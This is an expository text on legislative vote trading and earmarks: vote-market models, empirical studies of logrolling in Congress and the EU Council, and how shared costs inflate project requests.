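Each bill passes by two votes to one, so the council builds everything, and every member loses 1. North may foresee this, but voting against the first bill would only make her lose another 0.5. She can't stop the third bill, which South and East support.

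The trick works only if half the money brings half the gain. That is plausible for miles of road, but half a library may be worth nothing. A real chair would also know less about what members want. Even so, Câmara and Eguia show that for a wide range of preferences, the set of bills that is best for such a chair leaves a majority no better off, and possibly worse off.

A chair can also use a package to pass something that no member wants. North and South each gain 1 from the bill with the library and the pool, so they would still vote for it if the chair added a provision that made every member 0.9 worse off. Members would never have passed that provision by trading votes among themselves. An analyst therefore can't assume that a provision in a successful bill had any support of its own.

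Packages can help too, as a bill with all three projects would when H = 5. They can also protect people with strong objections. Suppose each of several proposals pleases a majority a little and hurts one member a lot, with a different member hurt each time. The proposals may all pass separately but fail as one bill, because each member would have to accept the proposal that hurts her to get the others.

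### Why a market for votes tends towards one buyer

Money might seem to solve the problem, since people who care a lot could pay those who care less. Casella and Macé illustrate the difficulty with three voters. Ann would gain 12 from a proposal and Alex would gain 10, while Bob would lose 30. The proposal passes two to one, and total welfare falls by 8. If Bob bought Ann's and Alex's votes for 13 each, everyone would be better off, because Ann and Alex would each get more than the proposal is worth to them and Bob would pay 26 to avoid losing 30.

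But Bob needs only one more vote, so in an open market he wouldn't buy two. At a price between 12 and 30, Ann and Alex both want to sell, but one of them can't find a buyer. Between 10 and 12, Alex sells to Bob, which makes Ann's vote worthless, so she tries to sell hers too. Below 10, Bob wants to buy, but neither of the others will sell. No price makes the number of votes for sale equal the number people want to buy.

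Casella and colleagues avoid this problem by letting voters choose at random between buying and selling. Supply and demand then have to match only on average, and a lottery determines who misses out. The price for these three voters is 6. Alex offers a vote, Bob tries to buy one, and Ann does either with equal probability. If Ann sells, Bob gets a second vote and controls the decision. If she tries to buy, she and Bob have equal chances of getting Alex's vote. Bob therefore controls the decision three times in four, and Ann once in four.

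In this equilibrium, any trade of votes leaves one person in control. In a larger committee, everyone except the two members with the strongest preferences offers to sell. The member with the strongest preferences tries to buy enough votes for a majority, and the member with the second-strongest switches between buying and selling. Buyers are bidding for the whole decision, because votes short of a majority or beyond it are useless.

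Whether this improves on majority rule depends on how much the winner cares compared with everyone else. With the market, the proposal passes only one time in four, so the expected change in total welfare is −2, compared with −8 under majority rule. The payments cancel out because they go from one voter to another. Now suppose Bob would lose only 15. The proposal would then raise total welfare by 7, but the three would trade as before, so the expected gain would fall from 7 under majority rule to 1.75 with the market.

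Large electorates make matters worse. Casella and colleagues prove that if both sides feel equally strongly on average, a big enough committee does worse with a vote market than with simple majority rule. Casella and Macé describe a related result for a society with a known minority, whose chance of winning approaches one half as the electorate grows, however small its share of the population.

In the laboratory, one person gained control less often than the theory predicted, but in small markets the rate rose to 80 percent with practice. An observer would also learn little from such a market about how strongly most people feel, because nearly everyone offers to sell, including people who care almost as much as the runner-up, and the price depends mainly on the runner-up's stake. Among real voters, the highest bidder might be the richest person rather than the one who cares most.

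### When trading does help

Jones calculates how often a trade can be expected to help the whole group when two voters trade without knowing each other's preferences. In the simplest case, each voter's gain or loss on each of two issues is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Each voter gives up their vote on the issue they care less about.

A trade that changes a result overturns a majority, so among the people who aren't trading, one more person loses than gains. The average stake is 1/2, so over two issues the non-traders together lose an average of 1. The partner's average stake is 2/3 in the more important issue and 1/3 in the other, for an average gain of 1/3. The trade therefore raises the group's expected total only if the trader gains more than 2/3, which happens in just one offered trade in nine. The average trader gains only 1/3, so the average trade lowers the group's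 total.

Whether a vote trade helps the group depends on how strongly people feel. About 24.5 percent of trades help if most voters care little about either issue, and none do if most care a great deal. If opponents usually feel strongly and supporters hardly care, about 95 percent help, though the benefit shrinks once everyone can trade. Using answers about economic inequality and government regulation from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, Jones found that about 38.5 percent of trades would help.

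These percentages count the trades that help without showing how much they help. The survey figure also depends on treating answers on a seven-point scale as if they measured everyone's welfare in the same unit. More encouragingly, Jones finds that the trades that help the group most also help the traders most, so members would do less damage if they traded only when they had a lot to gain.

Legislators can also make promises that depend on the outcome. Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, study a committee whose members keep their own votes but promise each other payments or favors if a reform passes, or if it fails. A concession written into a bill works like this, because it takes effect only if the bill passes. If members can coordinate and nobody withdraws a promise without the recipient's consent, stable sets of promises exist, and all of them lead to the outcome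 with the higher total welfare.

Suppose Bob promised Alex 10 if the proposal failed and promised Ann nothing. Ann could then offer Alex up to 12 to help pass it. To rule out such counteroffers, Bob has to promise 22 in all, which is what the proposal is worth to Ann and Alex together. He can afford this if he stands to lose 30, but not if he stands to lose only 15. With the smaller loss, the proposal passes, although Ann and Alex may have to promise Bob something to stop him from buying one of their votes. Because Ann can bid for Alex's vote, Bob has to take account of her loss, which he could ignore when he only had to buy one vote.

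The conditions are demanding. Everyone must know what everyone else wants, promises must be enforceable, and members must be able to organize in groups of any size. If members can withdraw their promises, there may be no stable result. The theory also counts only the welfare of committee members, so a deal that suits all of them could still harm the public.

In an older model by Philipson and Snyder, which Casella and Macé review, a floor manager coordinates the vote market and lets the minority buy the decision only if every member of the majority agrees to sell. Nobody loses from such a sale, but the veto also blocks some worthwhile sales. For example, two opponents who would each lose 4 can't buy out three supporters who would gain 1, 1 and 5. The supporters share the money equally, so the opponents would have to pay 15 to satisfy the one who would gain 5, and they have only 8 at stake.

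Vote trading also works better when the outcome isn't all or nothing. Under a power-sharing rule, a proposal that gets 60 percent of the votes has 60 percent of its full effect, as when parties divide a budget in proportion to their votes. Every vote then moves the outcome by the same amount, so votes keep their value even after one side has a majority.

Xefteris and Ziros found that if members don't know each other's preferences and either side is equally likely to benefit, vote trading under a power-sharing rule leaves nobody worse off on average. People who don't trade are as likely to gain from other people's trades as to lose. But if everyone's preferences are public, only the keenest member on each side buys votes, and total welfare may fall. In a laboratory test of the power-sharing rule, participants also gained overall, but some lost in the long run.

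### The verdict of the 2021 review

Casella and Macé conclude that neither vote trading nor vote markets reliably improve on majority rule, because the gains depend on "strong and restrictive assumptions". Sixty years after Buchanan and Tullock wrote, they find it hard to share their optimism. They see more promise in storable votes and in a version of quadratic voting that also lets people shift their own votes between decisions. But they doubt that these gains settle whether a society should give up majority rule, which voters understand and accept.

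Nearly all the models in the review assume that members know what they want. Casella and Macé leave open whether trading could help by moving votes to better-informed people. They also exclude two large bodies of research, one on selling votes to candidates and lobbyists and one on vote trading in real legislatures. Their verdict therefore rests on theory and on experiments in which the researchers set the payoffs. In a real legislature, an analyst has to infer members' preferences from votes that the members may have traded.

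## Telling strong preferences apart from power and loyalty in real legislatures

Even an analyst who knew the terms of every deal might not be able to tell why a member did well out of a bargain. The member's district may care more than the others, or she may have more bargaining power, and the terms can look the same either way.

Suppose North and South have agreed to build South's pool and now have to settle its budget. North would rather spend nothing, while South wants $9 million. With a budget of x million dollars, North loses s<sub>N</sub>x² and South loses s<sub>S</sub>(9 − x)², where s<sub>N</sub> and s<sub>S</sub> are the two districts' intensities in a common unit. Call the members' bargaining power w<sub>N</sub> and w<sub>S</sub>, and suppose they choose the budget that minimizes the weighted sum of their losses,

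w<sub>N</sub>s<sub>N</sub>x² + w<sub>S</sub>s<sub>S</sub>(9 − x)².

That budget is

x = 9w<sub>S</sub>s<sub>S</sub> / (w<sub>N</sub>s<sub>N</sub> + w<sub>S</sub>s<sub>S</sub>).

| | Intensity (North, South) | Power (North, South) | Budget they agree on | Budget with the lowest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South cares more | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | $6 million | $6 million |
| South has more power | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | $6 million | $4.5 million |

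Power and intensity enter the formula only as a product, so doubling South's intensity and halving his power does not change the budget. If South cares more and power is equal, the $6 million budget minimizes the two districts' total loss. If he has more power but the districts care equally, the same budget produces a total loss of 45, compared with 40.5 for a budget of $4.5 million. An AI policy optimizer that used only the $6 million figure and assumed equal power would estimate in both cases that South's district cared twice as much as North's.

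Further deals between the same members help a little. Suppose South also wants $9 million for a road, North again wants to spend nothing, and they settle on $3 million. Power multiplied by intensity was twice as high for South as for North on the pool, but only half as high on the road. If neither member's power has changed, South's intensity relative to North's is a quarter as high for the road as for the pool. But power often does change with the subject, because a committee chair has more say over her committee's bills. Members also tend to seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts, which makes power and intensity rise together.

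To tell strong preferences from power, the analyst needs evidence from outside the deal. A survey of the two districts could measure how strongly residents feel, or the chamber's rules might give a rough measure of power. A change in power alone would work too. Suppose South loses a chairmanship because his party lost seats elsewhere, and the two members then negotiate over a similar pool. If the budget falls to $4.5 million, his earlier success came from the chairmanship. If it stays at $6 million, his district probably cares more.

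### A bargain that everyone admits

Most researchers who study real legislatures begin by asking whether members traded votes at all. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, point out that both sides of a trade want to keep it secret, since a vote for an opponent's bill may surprise the member's voters and allies.

The food stamp program, which helps poor Americans buy food, is an exception. Ferejohn (1986) examines the usual account of it in *Logrolling in an Institutional Context*. In that account, members from farming districts were finding it harder to pass their commodity programs, and urban members couldn't get welfare programs through a Congress with conservative leaders, so each group agreed to support the other's program. Congressmen of all kinds told this story, and Ferejohn found plenty of anecdotes to support it.

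Ferejohn nevertheless thought that "it passed because of a logroll" explained very little. If the programs needed a logroll to pass, some majority must have preferred another package to the one that passed. Farm members might have joined with supporters of public housing instead, for example. He concluded that many other outcomes must have been equally possible. "Equally" seems too strong, because a chamber's procedures decide which packages reach a vote, and he allowed that procedures could let one package through. Urban members who accepted farm subsidies to get food stamps presumably cared more about food stamps. But if other packages could have passed, the bargain doesn't show that city and farm voters felt more strongly about these programs than other groups felt about programs that never got into a package.

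Researchers have studied farm votes because many farm groups are too small to win alone. *Vote trading on farm legislation in the U.S. House*, a study of legislation from 1985 and 1986, found an active coalition between tobacco, sugar, peanut and dairy farmers and representatives of the poor. Wheat, rice and cotton farmers were much less active, and feed-grain growers took no part. Feed-grain growers may have needed fewer outside votes, so their absence doesn't show that they cared less about their subsidies.

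Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, looked for trades in patterns in members' votes that the usual factors don't explain. Suppose an analyst predicts votes on sugar and peanuts from the farms in each district. If the same members support both more than predicted, they may be trading votes, or they may share an ideology that favors farm subsidies. Stratmann's model allows for both possibilities. He found signs of vote-trading coalitions on some votes but not others, and his results cast doubt on the importance of members' personal ideology. In a later study of subsidies for urban, labor and farm interests, *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (1995), he concluded that trading was widespread, that it had changed many Democrats' votes, and that their party helped arrange it. The party's role in arranging trades also lets it decide whose requests to take up.

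Campaign contributions also make votes harder to interpret. A member may vote for sugar subsidies because sugar growers gave to her campaign, or they may have given because they expected her vote. An analyst who leaves out contributions could mistake a donor's influence for a district's need. In *Political Action Committee Contributions and U.S. Congressional Voting on Sugar Legislation*, Brooks, Cameron and Carter (1998) modeled the votes together with contributions from both sides of the sugar debate, and allowed for logrolling.

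### Senators who went to the same university

Cohen and Malloy (2014), in *Friends in High Places*, used university ties to look for vote trades. They collected the votes of 209 senators from 1989 to 2008 and recorded which of them had attended the same universities. Most of these ties were decades old, so the senators couldn't have formed them to pass a bill. Cohen and Malloy found that a senator was more likely to vote yes when more of her fellow alumni did, even after accounting for how her party and her state's other senator voted.

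They illustrate this with a spending bill for energy and water projects. Phil Gramm, a Republican from Texas, supported it, as one would expect of a senator from an oil state. So did Zell Miller, a Democrat from Georgia, where the energy industry was small. Both men had attended the University of Georgia. Only six Democrats voted for the bill, and Georgia's other Democratic senator voted against it. The example is weak on its own, because Miller was a conservative who often sided with Republicans.

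Alumni might also vote alike because they think alike. To test this, Cohen and Malloy used keywords in the text of bills to sort them by industry, and counted a bill as relevant to a senator if a publicly traded company in that industry was based in her state. The link between her votes and her fellow alumni's was nearly twice as strong on bills that were irrelevant to her. It also nearly doubled when the yes votes came within three percentage points of 60, the number needed to overcome a filibuster. On votes that were both close and irrelevant to her, the link was more than three times as strong as on other votes.

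They then divided each senator's fellow alumni into those with a stake in the bill and those without. If alumni voted together because they shared an outlook, the votes of those without a stake should have predicted hers best, since they had no local industry to consider. But only the votes of alumni with a stake predicted hers. At its strongest, this link was more than half as large as the link between her vote and that of the other senator from her state. This is good evidence that senators who want something persuade colleagues who don't much mind, as Buchanan and Tullock expected.

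But power matters too. Cohen and Malloy found that senators outside the three most influential committees tended to vote like fellow alumni who sat on those committees, while the votes of other alumni had essentially no effect. A senator with a strong interest in a bill but a minor committee seat may therefore get little help from her old university friends. So although senators who give way reveal that they have little at stake, we can't tell whether those who get their way have a strong interest in the bill or are powerful.

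The measure of stakes is also crude, because a state whose residents work in an industry's factories counts as uninterested if all the companies are headquartered elsewhere. Cohen and Malloy also acknowledge that these trades can harm states outside the network, as the library and pool deal harmed East.

### Looking for returned favors

Guerrero and Matter searched for trades on a much larger scale, using more than 9 million votes from forty years of roll calls in both chambers. They first used lopsided votes to place each member on a line from left to right, assuming that members vote sincerely when the result isn't in doubt. They then predicted how each member would vote when the margin was five votes or fewer. A member who voted yes when the model predicted no had deviated from her usual position.

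If a colleague had sponsored or cosponsored the bill, Guerrero and Matter treated the deviation as a possible favor to that colleague. It counted as a trade only if the colleague had also deviated in her favor on another bill and the exchange could have benefited both of them. Some favors will appear to be returned by accident, so they compared the results with simulations in which members deviated at random. If t is the observed level of trading and t<sub>0</sub> is the average level in the simulations, their index is

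ℓ = (t − t<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − t<sub>0</sub>).

An index of zero means members returned favors no more often than expected by chance. Among the settings where the index was positive and statistically significant, it averaged 0.019 in the Senate and 0.008 in the House.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Members who took part | 140 (37%) | 538 (31%) |
| Bills affected | 173 (6.0%) | 228 (2.1%) |
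| Votes traded | 810 (0.07%) | 4,114 (0.05%) |
| Share of trades between parties | 63% | 42% |

Traded votes are a tiny share of all votes here partly because the method looks only for yes votes on close roll calls. It also misses deals that members make before a bill reaches the floor, packages, and many participants in group bargains. Guerrero and Matter can test whether members return favors more often than chance would predict, but they acknowledge that they can't confirm that any particular pair of votes was a trade.

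Using a single line also makes it harder to tell how strong preferences are. Suppose a conservative from a farming district votes for a liberal colleague's crop insurance bill. Her district may badly want crop insurance, but the model predicts a no vote, so it may classify her vote as a favor. The votes that look most like concessions could therefore include some that reflect the strongest local preferences.

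Trading between and within parties fell sharply in the most recent Congresses studied, when polarization was very high. If that decline is real, a district's needs may have left fewer traces in the later record even if its residents cared about them as much as before.

### House members and their old schoolmates

In *Logrolling in Congress*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023) also use school ties, but they compare votes on the same bill. They studied every roll call in the House from 2005 to 2015, about 2.5 million individual votes. They counted two members as connected if they had graduated from the same high school, college or university within four years of each other.

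The House often votes several times on one bill, for example on amendments and then on final passage. Battaglini and colleagues test whether a member tends to change her vote between roll calls when her old schoolmates change theirs, after allowing for her usual voting habits and for how her party's leaders, her state's delegation and her committee colleagues voted. Because both votes concern the same bill, her general attitude to the bill can't explain the change. This improves on comparing different bills, but it doesn't rule out shared tastes. She and her old schoolmates might all like a farm bill's nutrition amendment and dislike its sugar amendment.

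Members tended to vote with their schoolmates, mainly when more than half of the schoolmates took the same side. The position of the party's leaders was about seven times as strong a predictor. To see whether vote trading explained this pattern, Battaglini and colleagues identified each member's main policy topic from the bills she sponsored or cosponsored, and counted votes on that topic as important to her agenda.

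The schoolmates' influence was weakest when a vote was important both to the member's party and to her own agenda, and strongest when it was important to neither. Battaglini and colleagues estimated the ratio between the strongest and weakest influence at about 55 to 1. They found the same pattern for yes and no votes. Members also tended to skip votes when their schoolmates did, but only on topics outside their own agenda.

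However, the 55-fold difference is misleading. Battaglini and colleagues standardized each effect by multiplying it by how much the corresponding condition varied in the data, which makes effects under rare conditions look small. Only about 1 percent of votes are on a member's main topic. If we undo this step using their published averages, and assume that the conditions occur independently, the difference falls to between five and ten to one. Most of the remaining difference comes from the party. When the party had no clear stake, schoolmates had only about one and a half times as much influence on other topics as on the member's main topic. This calculation is rough, but the result is closer to what Cohen and Malloy found in the Senate.

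The pattern still gives some support to the argument from intensity. A member who follows her friends on housing but resists them on farming probably cares more about farming. An optimizer could use that as weak evidence of her priorities if it accounted for her party's position, though her voters' priorities may be different.

### What members get in return

The other half of a trade should show what a member wants enough to give up votes for it. Battaglini and colleagues built a network of support among connected members. They counted Ben as supporting Ann if he voted as she did when a vote concerned her main topic but not his. On average, members gave such support on 71 percent of these votes, and more than 90 percent of supporters received support in return.

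These figures probably overstate trading. Two members of the same party agree on most votes without making a deal, and this method counts each agreement as support. Because ordinary agreement is mutual, it would also look like a returned favor. Guerrero and Matter avoid this problem by counting only votes that go against a member's predicted position, which may be one reason they find so much less trading in the House.

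Battaglini and colleagues scored each member by adding up direct support, support for her supporters, and so on. If G is the table of support between members and φ is a discount between 0 and 1, the scores are

c = 1 + φG1 + φ²G²1 + φ³G³1 + …,

where 1 stands for a column of ones. A member with no supporters scores 1. Support from someone who has many supporters counts for more, because that person may be able to bring others along.

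A higher score didn't predict more legislative success in the same two-year Congress or the next one. The measure of success counted how many of a member's own bills advanced and became law, with more weight on important ones. Giving support didn't predict success either.

But both giving and receiving support predicted promotion in the next Congress. A promotion meant getting a seat on a powerful committee, becoming a committee chair for the first time, joining the party leadership, or moving to the Senate or the executive branch. About 12.5 percent of members were promoted after each Congress. One extra point on the score for support received was associated with a chance of promotion about 1.5 percentage points higher, and the result for support given was similar. Both estimates are only just statistically significant. Members who were better at passing their own bills were less likely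 to be promoted.

Vote trading seems to have a small effect on promotion, although Battaglini and colleagues call it a strong predictor. By their figures, a member with two or three typical supporters scores about 1.3, so those supporters would raise her chance of promotion by roughly half a percentage point. Ambition could explain even that, since members who hope to become leaders may try harder to vote with their friends.

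They suggest that trading votes signals loyalty to a group, which then helps its members rise. If they are right, the trades provide only half of the information that Buchanan and Tullock's argument needs. A member still gives way on the issues she cares less about, but in return she gets help with her career, which may not reflect any strong wish in her district. Promotion also gives her more power in later bargains, and an observer who ignored how she got that power could mistake the rewards of her loyalty for evidence of her district's needs.

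This interpretation is uncertain, because the measure of success leaves out much of what a district might gain. A member could use her friends' votes to block a harmful bill, change someone else's bill or secure an earmark, and none of these would improve her record of passing her own bills.

### Asking negotiators how much their governments care

Research on the European Union comes closer to providing the outside evidence needed in the pool example. National ministers negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, where governments prefer not to disagree in public. Bicchi and Arregui (2025), in *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU*, explain that votes against proposals are rare, so voting records may hide much of the real disagreement. Researchers therefore interviewed politicians, diplomats and civil servants who had taken part in the negotiations.

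The largest collection is the Decision-Making in the European Union project. *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Arregui and Perarnaud 2022) describes the project's third version, which covers 363 disputed issues from 141 proposals and draws on 494 interviews. For each issue, experts described the initial position of every national government, the European Commission and the European Parliament. They also estimated salience, meaning how much each government or institution cared about the issue. Measures of bargaining power have to come from another source, such as voting rules.

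An analyst who knows the positions, salience and final decision can infer each side's power, but the answer depends on how negotiators bargain. In a standard model, the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose two governments are dividing €10 million, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and one values every euro twice as much as the other. If that government receives x million, the product is 2x(10 − x), which is highest when x = 5, with or without the 2. A government that cares twice as much about everything, including failure to agree, therefore gets nothing extra. The solution can still reflect intensity when there are several issues, because each government can give way on the ones that matter less to it.

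Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, tested competing models on 66 EU decisions. Some models included political power, while others, such as the Nash solution, used only preferences. The model that predicted best used the salience of each disputed issue. This is some of the strongest evidence that legislative outcomes respond to how much the negotiators care, because the researchers measured salience separately from the outcomes.

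They also distinguished power from luck, following the political theorist Brian Barry. Suppose three governments with equal power and equally strong preferences want budgets of 0, 5 and 10. A compromise at the average gives the middle government exactly what it wants, but only by luck. An analyst who counted only successes would overestimate both its power and the strength of its preferences.

The salience scores also have weaknesses. Arregui and Perarnaud note that scholars can interpret a high score to mean either that a government has a lot to lose or that it is pushing hard. A government with many diplomats can push hard on a minor matter. Bicchi and Arregui add that interviewers and experts may be biased, and that nobody can calculate how much confidence to place in the scores. The interviews also miss issues that powerful interests kept off the agenda. The newest version, *DEU IV* (2026),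 extends the approach to 113 issues in the European Parliament, using documents, amendments and interviews with 119 experts.

Bicchi and Arregui consider whether language models could replace the interviews by estimating positions from official texts. They worry about political bias and about accuracy on complicated documents. Better models may be more accurate, but the Council rarely publishes individual governments' positions, so the necessary text often doesn't exist.

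In *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, Finke and Bailer (2019) applied three bargaining models to the reforms that followed the eurozone crisis. They found that pressure from financial markets mattered most at the height of the crisis and weakened the debtor countries' bargaining position. Those countries had an enormous amount at stake, but they urgently needed an agreement. An analyst who inferred how strongly they felt from their concessions would have concluded that they cared less just when the decisions mattered most to them.

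## What earmarks reveal and what they buy

Earmarks are better documented than most political bargains. Members of the US House must publish every project they ask for, and Congress later publishes the projects it funds, with each sponsor's name. An analyst can therefore compare what members asked for with what they got, which isn't possible from the record of an ordinary vote trade.

### How a project gets into a spending bill

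The House's definition of an earmark excludes local money awarded by a formula or a competition (Lynch 2021, *Community Project Funding*). By the mid-2000s Congress was earmarking nearly $30 billion for 14,000 projects a year, according to LegBranch's *How pork-barrel spending shapes the ideological composition of Congress*. The most notorious was a $400 million "Bridge to Nowhere" in Alaska, which lawmakers dropped after a public outcry.

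Congress stopped earmarking in 2011. The ban rested on party rules and committee practice, not on a law or a rule of either chamber, and leaders enforced it through their control of the agenda. In February 2021 the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the House's spending bills, invited requests again under new limits. The current limits come from that committee's *Community Project Funding Guidance* and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Reforms and Regulations for Congressionally Directed Spending in Fiscal Year 2027*.

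| | House, 2021 | House, fiscal 2027 | Senate, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per member | 10 | 20 | Varies by subcommittee |
| Cap on earmarks as a share of discretionary spending | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Money for businesses | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Members must also certify that neither they nor their close relatives have a financial interest in a project. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, checks a sample of funded projects.

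Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but towns and nonprofits had to apply to their member's office the winter before. Friedman (2026), in *FY 2027 Community Project Funding Resource Guide*, told applicants that her office could forward only twenty of the many proposals it would receive. House members sent their requests to the Appropriations Committee in March, with evidence of local support and the federal law that authorizes the spending, and then had to post them online. Four of the committee's twelve subcommittees, including Defense, took no projects, according to its *FY27 Guidance Overview* (2026). The subcommittee for labor, health and education accepted projects again after three years without them, mainly for hospitals, according to Roll Call's *Labor-HHS-Education earmarks are back in House, with limits* (2026).

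Subcommittee chairs choose among the requests, and the committee publishes their choices on the day it first takes up each bill. The two chambers must then agree on a final version. Senate rules require a complete list of projects to be public for 48 hours before the vote, and let a senator object to any project that was in neither chamber's bill. Even after the vote, the agency that pays out the money can deny it to a town it finds ineligible. In fiscal 2023, 19 agencies handled 7,234 projects worth about $15.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Implementing Congressionally Directed Spending* (2024).

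The limit on requests makes them more informative, because an office that can forward only twenty proposals has to leave out the ones it cares about less. In 2021, some subcommittees also let members rank their requests. But every office has the same limit, just as every Californian in the 2016 survey had the same 100 points. The requests may therefore show a district's priorities, but not how strongly it wants a project compared with other districts.

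### Local knowledge and payment for votes

The National Taxpayers Union's *Tracking FY 2027 Senate Earmark Requests* reports supporters' argument that lawmakers know local needs better than federal agencies do. A member may have heard from constituents about a failing water main that no federal formula takes into account. If she requests an earmark to replace it, her request reveals a need in her district.

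Evans (2004), in *Greasing the Wheels*, studied how leaders use earmarks to win votes for broad bills, such as a tax reform or a trade agreement. They add local projects to the bill for members whose votes they need. This differs from the farmers' bargain over roads, in which everyone was trading one local project for another.

Her opening example is the tax reform of 1985 and 1986, which aimed to cut personal tax rates by closing loopholes. Hours before the House committee voted, its chairman, Dan Rostenkowski, telephoned members to tell them about special tax breaks he had put in the bill for them. There were breaks for stadiums in Cleveland and Miami, for parking garages in Memphis, and for a savings and loan association in his own city of Chicago. Members who planned to vote against the bill got nothing. So Rostenkowski opened a few new loopholes to close many others. (House rules now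 require committees to disclose tax breaks for ten or fewer beneficiaries along with earmarks.)

Like a vote trade, an earmark given in exchange for a vote reveals only the receiving district's own priorities. Suppose two districts would each gain 3 from a new bridge, and party leaders need one more vote for a trade bill. The first district's member already supports the bill, but the second district would lose 2 from it. The leaders give the second district the bridge, its member votes yes, and the district ends up 1 ahead. The first district gets no bridge, though it needs one just as much. If the second district stood to lose 10 from the trade bill, a bridge wouldn't be enough, and the leaders would look for a vote from a district with less to lose. The bill would then pass over the second district's objection, and the district would get no bridge, even though it had the most to lose.

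Evans tested her account on highway bills, the North American Free Trade Agreement and Senate spending bills. *Highway Demonstration Projects and Voting on the Federal Highway Program* (2009), a chapter of her book, examines whether members who received projects then voted as the committee's leaders wanted. Members had an obvious reason to support final passage of a bill that funded their projects, so the harder test is whether they helped the leaders on earlier votes that could have defeated it.

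She concluded that pork "gets things done". Her evidence that leaders handed out projects strategically supports this, but that strategy also makes the projects' effect on votes hard to measure. If leaders give projects mainly to waverers, recipients may vote with them no more often than other members do, even though the projects changed many votes. If leaders reward members who already support them, the projects will seem to have changed more votes than they did.

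Evans defines a general-interest bill as one that affects the whole country or a large part of it, so such a bill may still cost more than it is worth. Projects that buy votes for a good bill can leave the public better off even if the projects themselves are wasteful, but they can also buy votes for a bad one.

### Why shared costs inflate demand

Suppose a country has 20 districts and each wants a road. Every mile costs $10 million. In each district the first mile is worth $19 million to residents and every further mile is worth $2 million less, so the fifth is worth $11 million and the tenth $1 million. Each road should be five miles long, because the sixth mile is worth only $9 million. But if all 20 districts split the cost of every road equally, a district pays only $0.5 million for each extra mile of its own road, so it will ask for ten miles.

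| Miles requested | This district's benefit | Its taxes | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every district asks for 5 | $75m | $50m | $25m |
| This district asks for 10, the others for 5 | $100m | $52.5m | $47.5m |
| This district asks for 5, the others for 10 | $75m | $97.5m | −$22.5m |
| Every district asks for 10 | $100m | $100m | $0 |

A district gains $22.5 million by asking for ten miles of road instead of five, whatever the other districts ask for. When every district asks for ten, the roads are worth no more than they cost.

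Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen derived the general result in 1981. Let B(x) be a district's benefit from a project of size x and C(x) its cost, which n districts share equally. The district's net gain from its own project is B(x) − C(x)/n, so it asks for more until

B′(x) = C′(x)/n,

where B′ and C′ are the benefit and cost of the last small addition. Total welfare is highest where B′(x) = C′(x). The more districts there are, the smaller each one's share of the cost and the further its request goes beyond that point. Economists call this the law of 1/n.

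Politics can make this worse because, as Evans points out, members can present money spent in the district as a benefit to the district. In the example, an eleventh mile would leave residents $1 million worse off even if it were free, perhaps because it would run through farmland they want to keep. But if $2 million of its cost went to local workers and the member counted their wages as a gain, she would see a gain of $1 million for $0.5 million in taxes and ask for the eleventh mile as well.

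Shared costs also hide how strongly each district wants its road. If one district valued every mile five times as much as the others do, its first mile would be worth $95 million and its tenth $5 million. It would still ask for ten miles, like the others, because an eleventh would do harm there too. An AI policy optimizer that used the requests to estimate need would therefore produce the same estimate for every district. If each district had to pay the full cost of its own road, the ordinary districts would ask for five miles and the one that values roads more would ask for nine.

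Making districts pay part of the cost helps with both problems. If each district pays half the cost of its own road directly and the country shares the rest, an extra mile costs the district $5.25 million. Ordinary districts then ask for seven miles, which leaves them $21 million better off, and the keener district asks for nine. Some federal programs that fund earmarks require a local contribution. But poor districts may struggle to pay it, so a smaller request could reflect a lack of money.

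### Does the law of 1/n hold?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Brian Knight's 2004 study of congressional votes on transportation projects in 1998. Members were more likely to support the projects if their districts received more money, and less likely if their districts paid more of the taxes. Knight used these responses to estimate how much spending would have been efficient, and concluded that Congress had spent too much, especially in politically powerful districts. His estimate assumes that members' votes reflect their districts' gains and losses.

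Studies of town councils have produced opposite findings on whether larger councils spend more. In Bavaria, state law gives a town more councillors once its population passes certain thresholds. In a 2010 study, Peter Egger and Marko Koethenbuerger compared towns just above and just below these thresholds and found that larger councils spent more. In a 2012 study, Per Pettersson-Lidbom used similar rules in Finland and Sweden and found that larger councils spent less. Both studies are only imperfect tests of the theory, because most of these councillors represent a whole town rather than a district.

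The prediction also depends on the legislature granting what members ask for. In the long debate Evans describes, some theorists expected a bare majority to share the money, as in the farmers' township. Others expected nearly every member to get a project, because members can't be sure of being in the winning majority and would rather be safe. American history doesn't fit the second view especially well. *Birth of Pork*, a study of local projects in Congress's first century, found that support for them mostly followed party and ideology, and that nearly everyone supported them only in the 1870s.

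The House today is closer to the second view. Its fiscal 2027 bills contain 6,694 projects, or about 15 per district, and no member could request more than 20. The number of projects is therefore weak evidence of which districts have the greatest needs. The committee also caps the total, so shared costs can't inflate it without limit. When demand exceeds the cap, the committee turns down requests.

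### Who gets the money

The fiscal 2027 House bills earmark $8.2 billion. Republicans, who hold the majority, secured about 59 percent of the money but only 39 percent of the projects, according to Roll Call's *Top GOP appropriators dominate earmarks in House bills* (2026). That is roughly $1.9 million per Republican project and $0.8 million per Democratic one. Four of the five members with the largest totals reached them in different ways.

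| Member | Position | Total | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cole | Chair, Appropriations Committee | $188.4m | $107m from the transportation and housing bill |
| Steve Scalise | Majority leader | $186.5m | $162m for hurricane protection near New Orleans |
| Randy Weber | Not on Appropriations | $131.2m | $100m to deepen a shipping channel |
| Steve Womack | Chair, transportation and housing subcommittee | $105.4m | $99.1m from his own subcommittee's bill |

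The highest-ranked Democrat, James Clyburn, was 52nd with $28.5 million.

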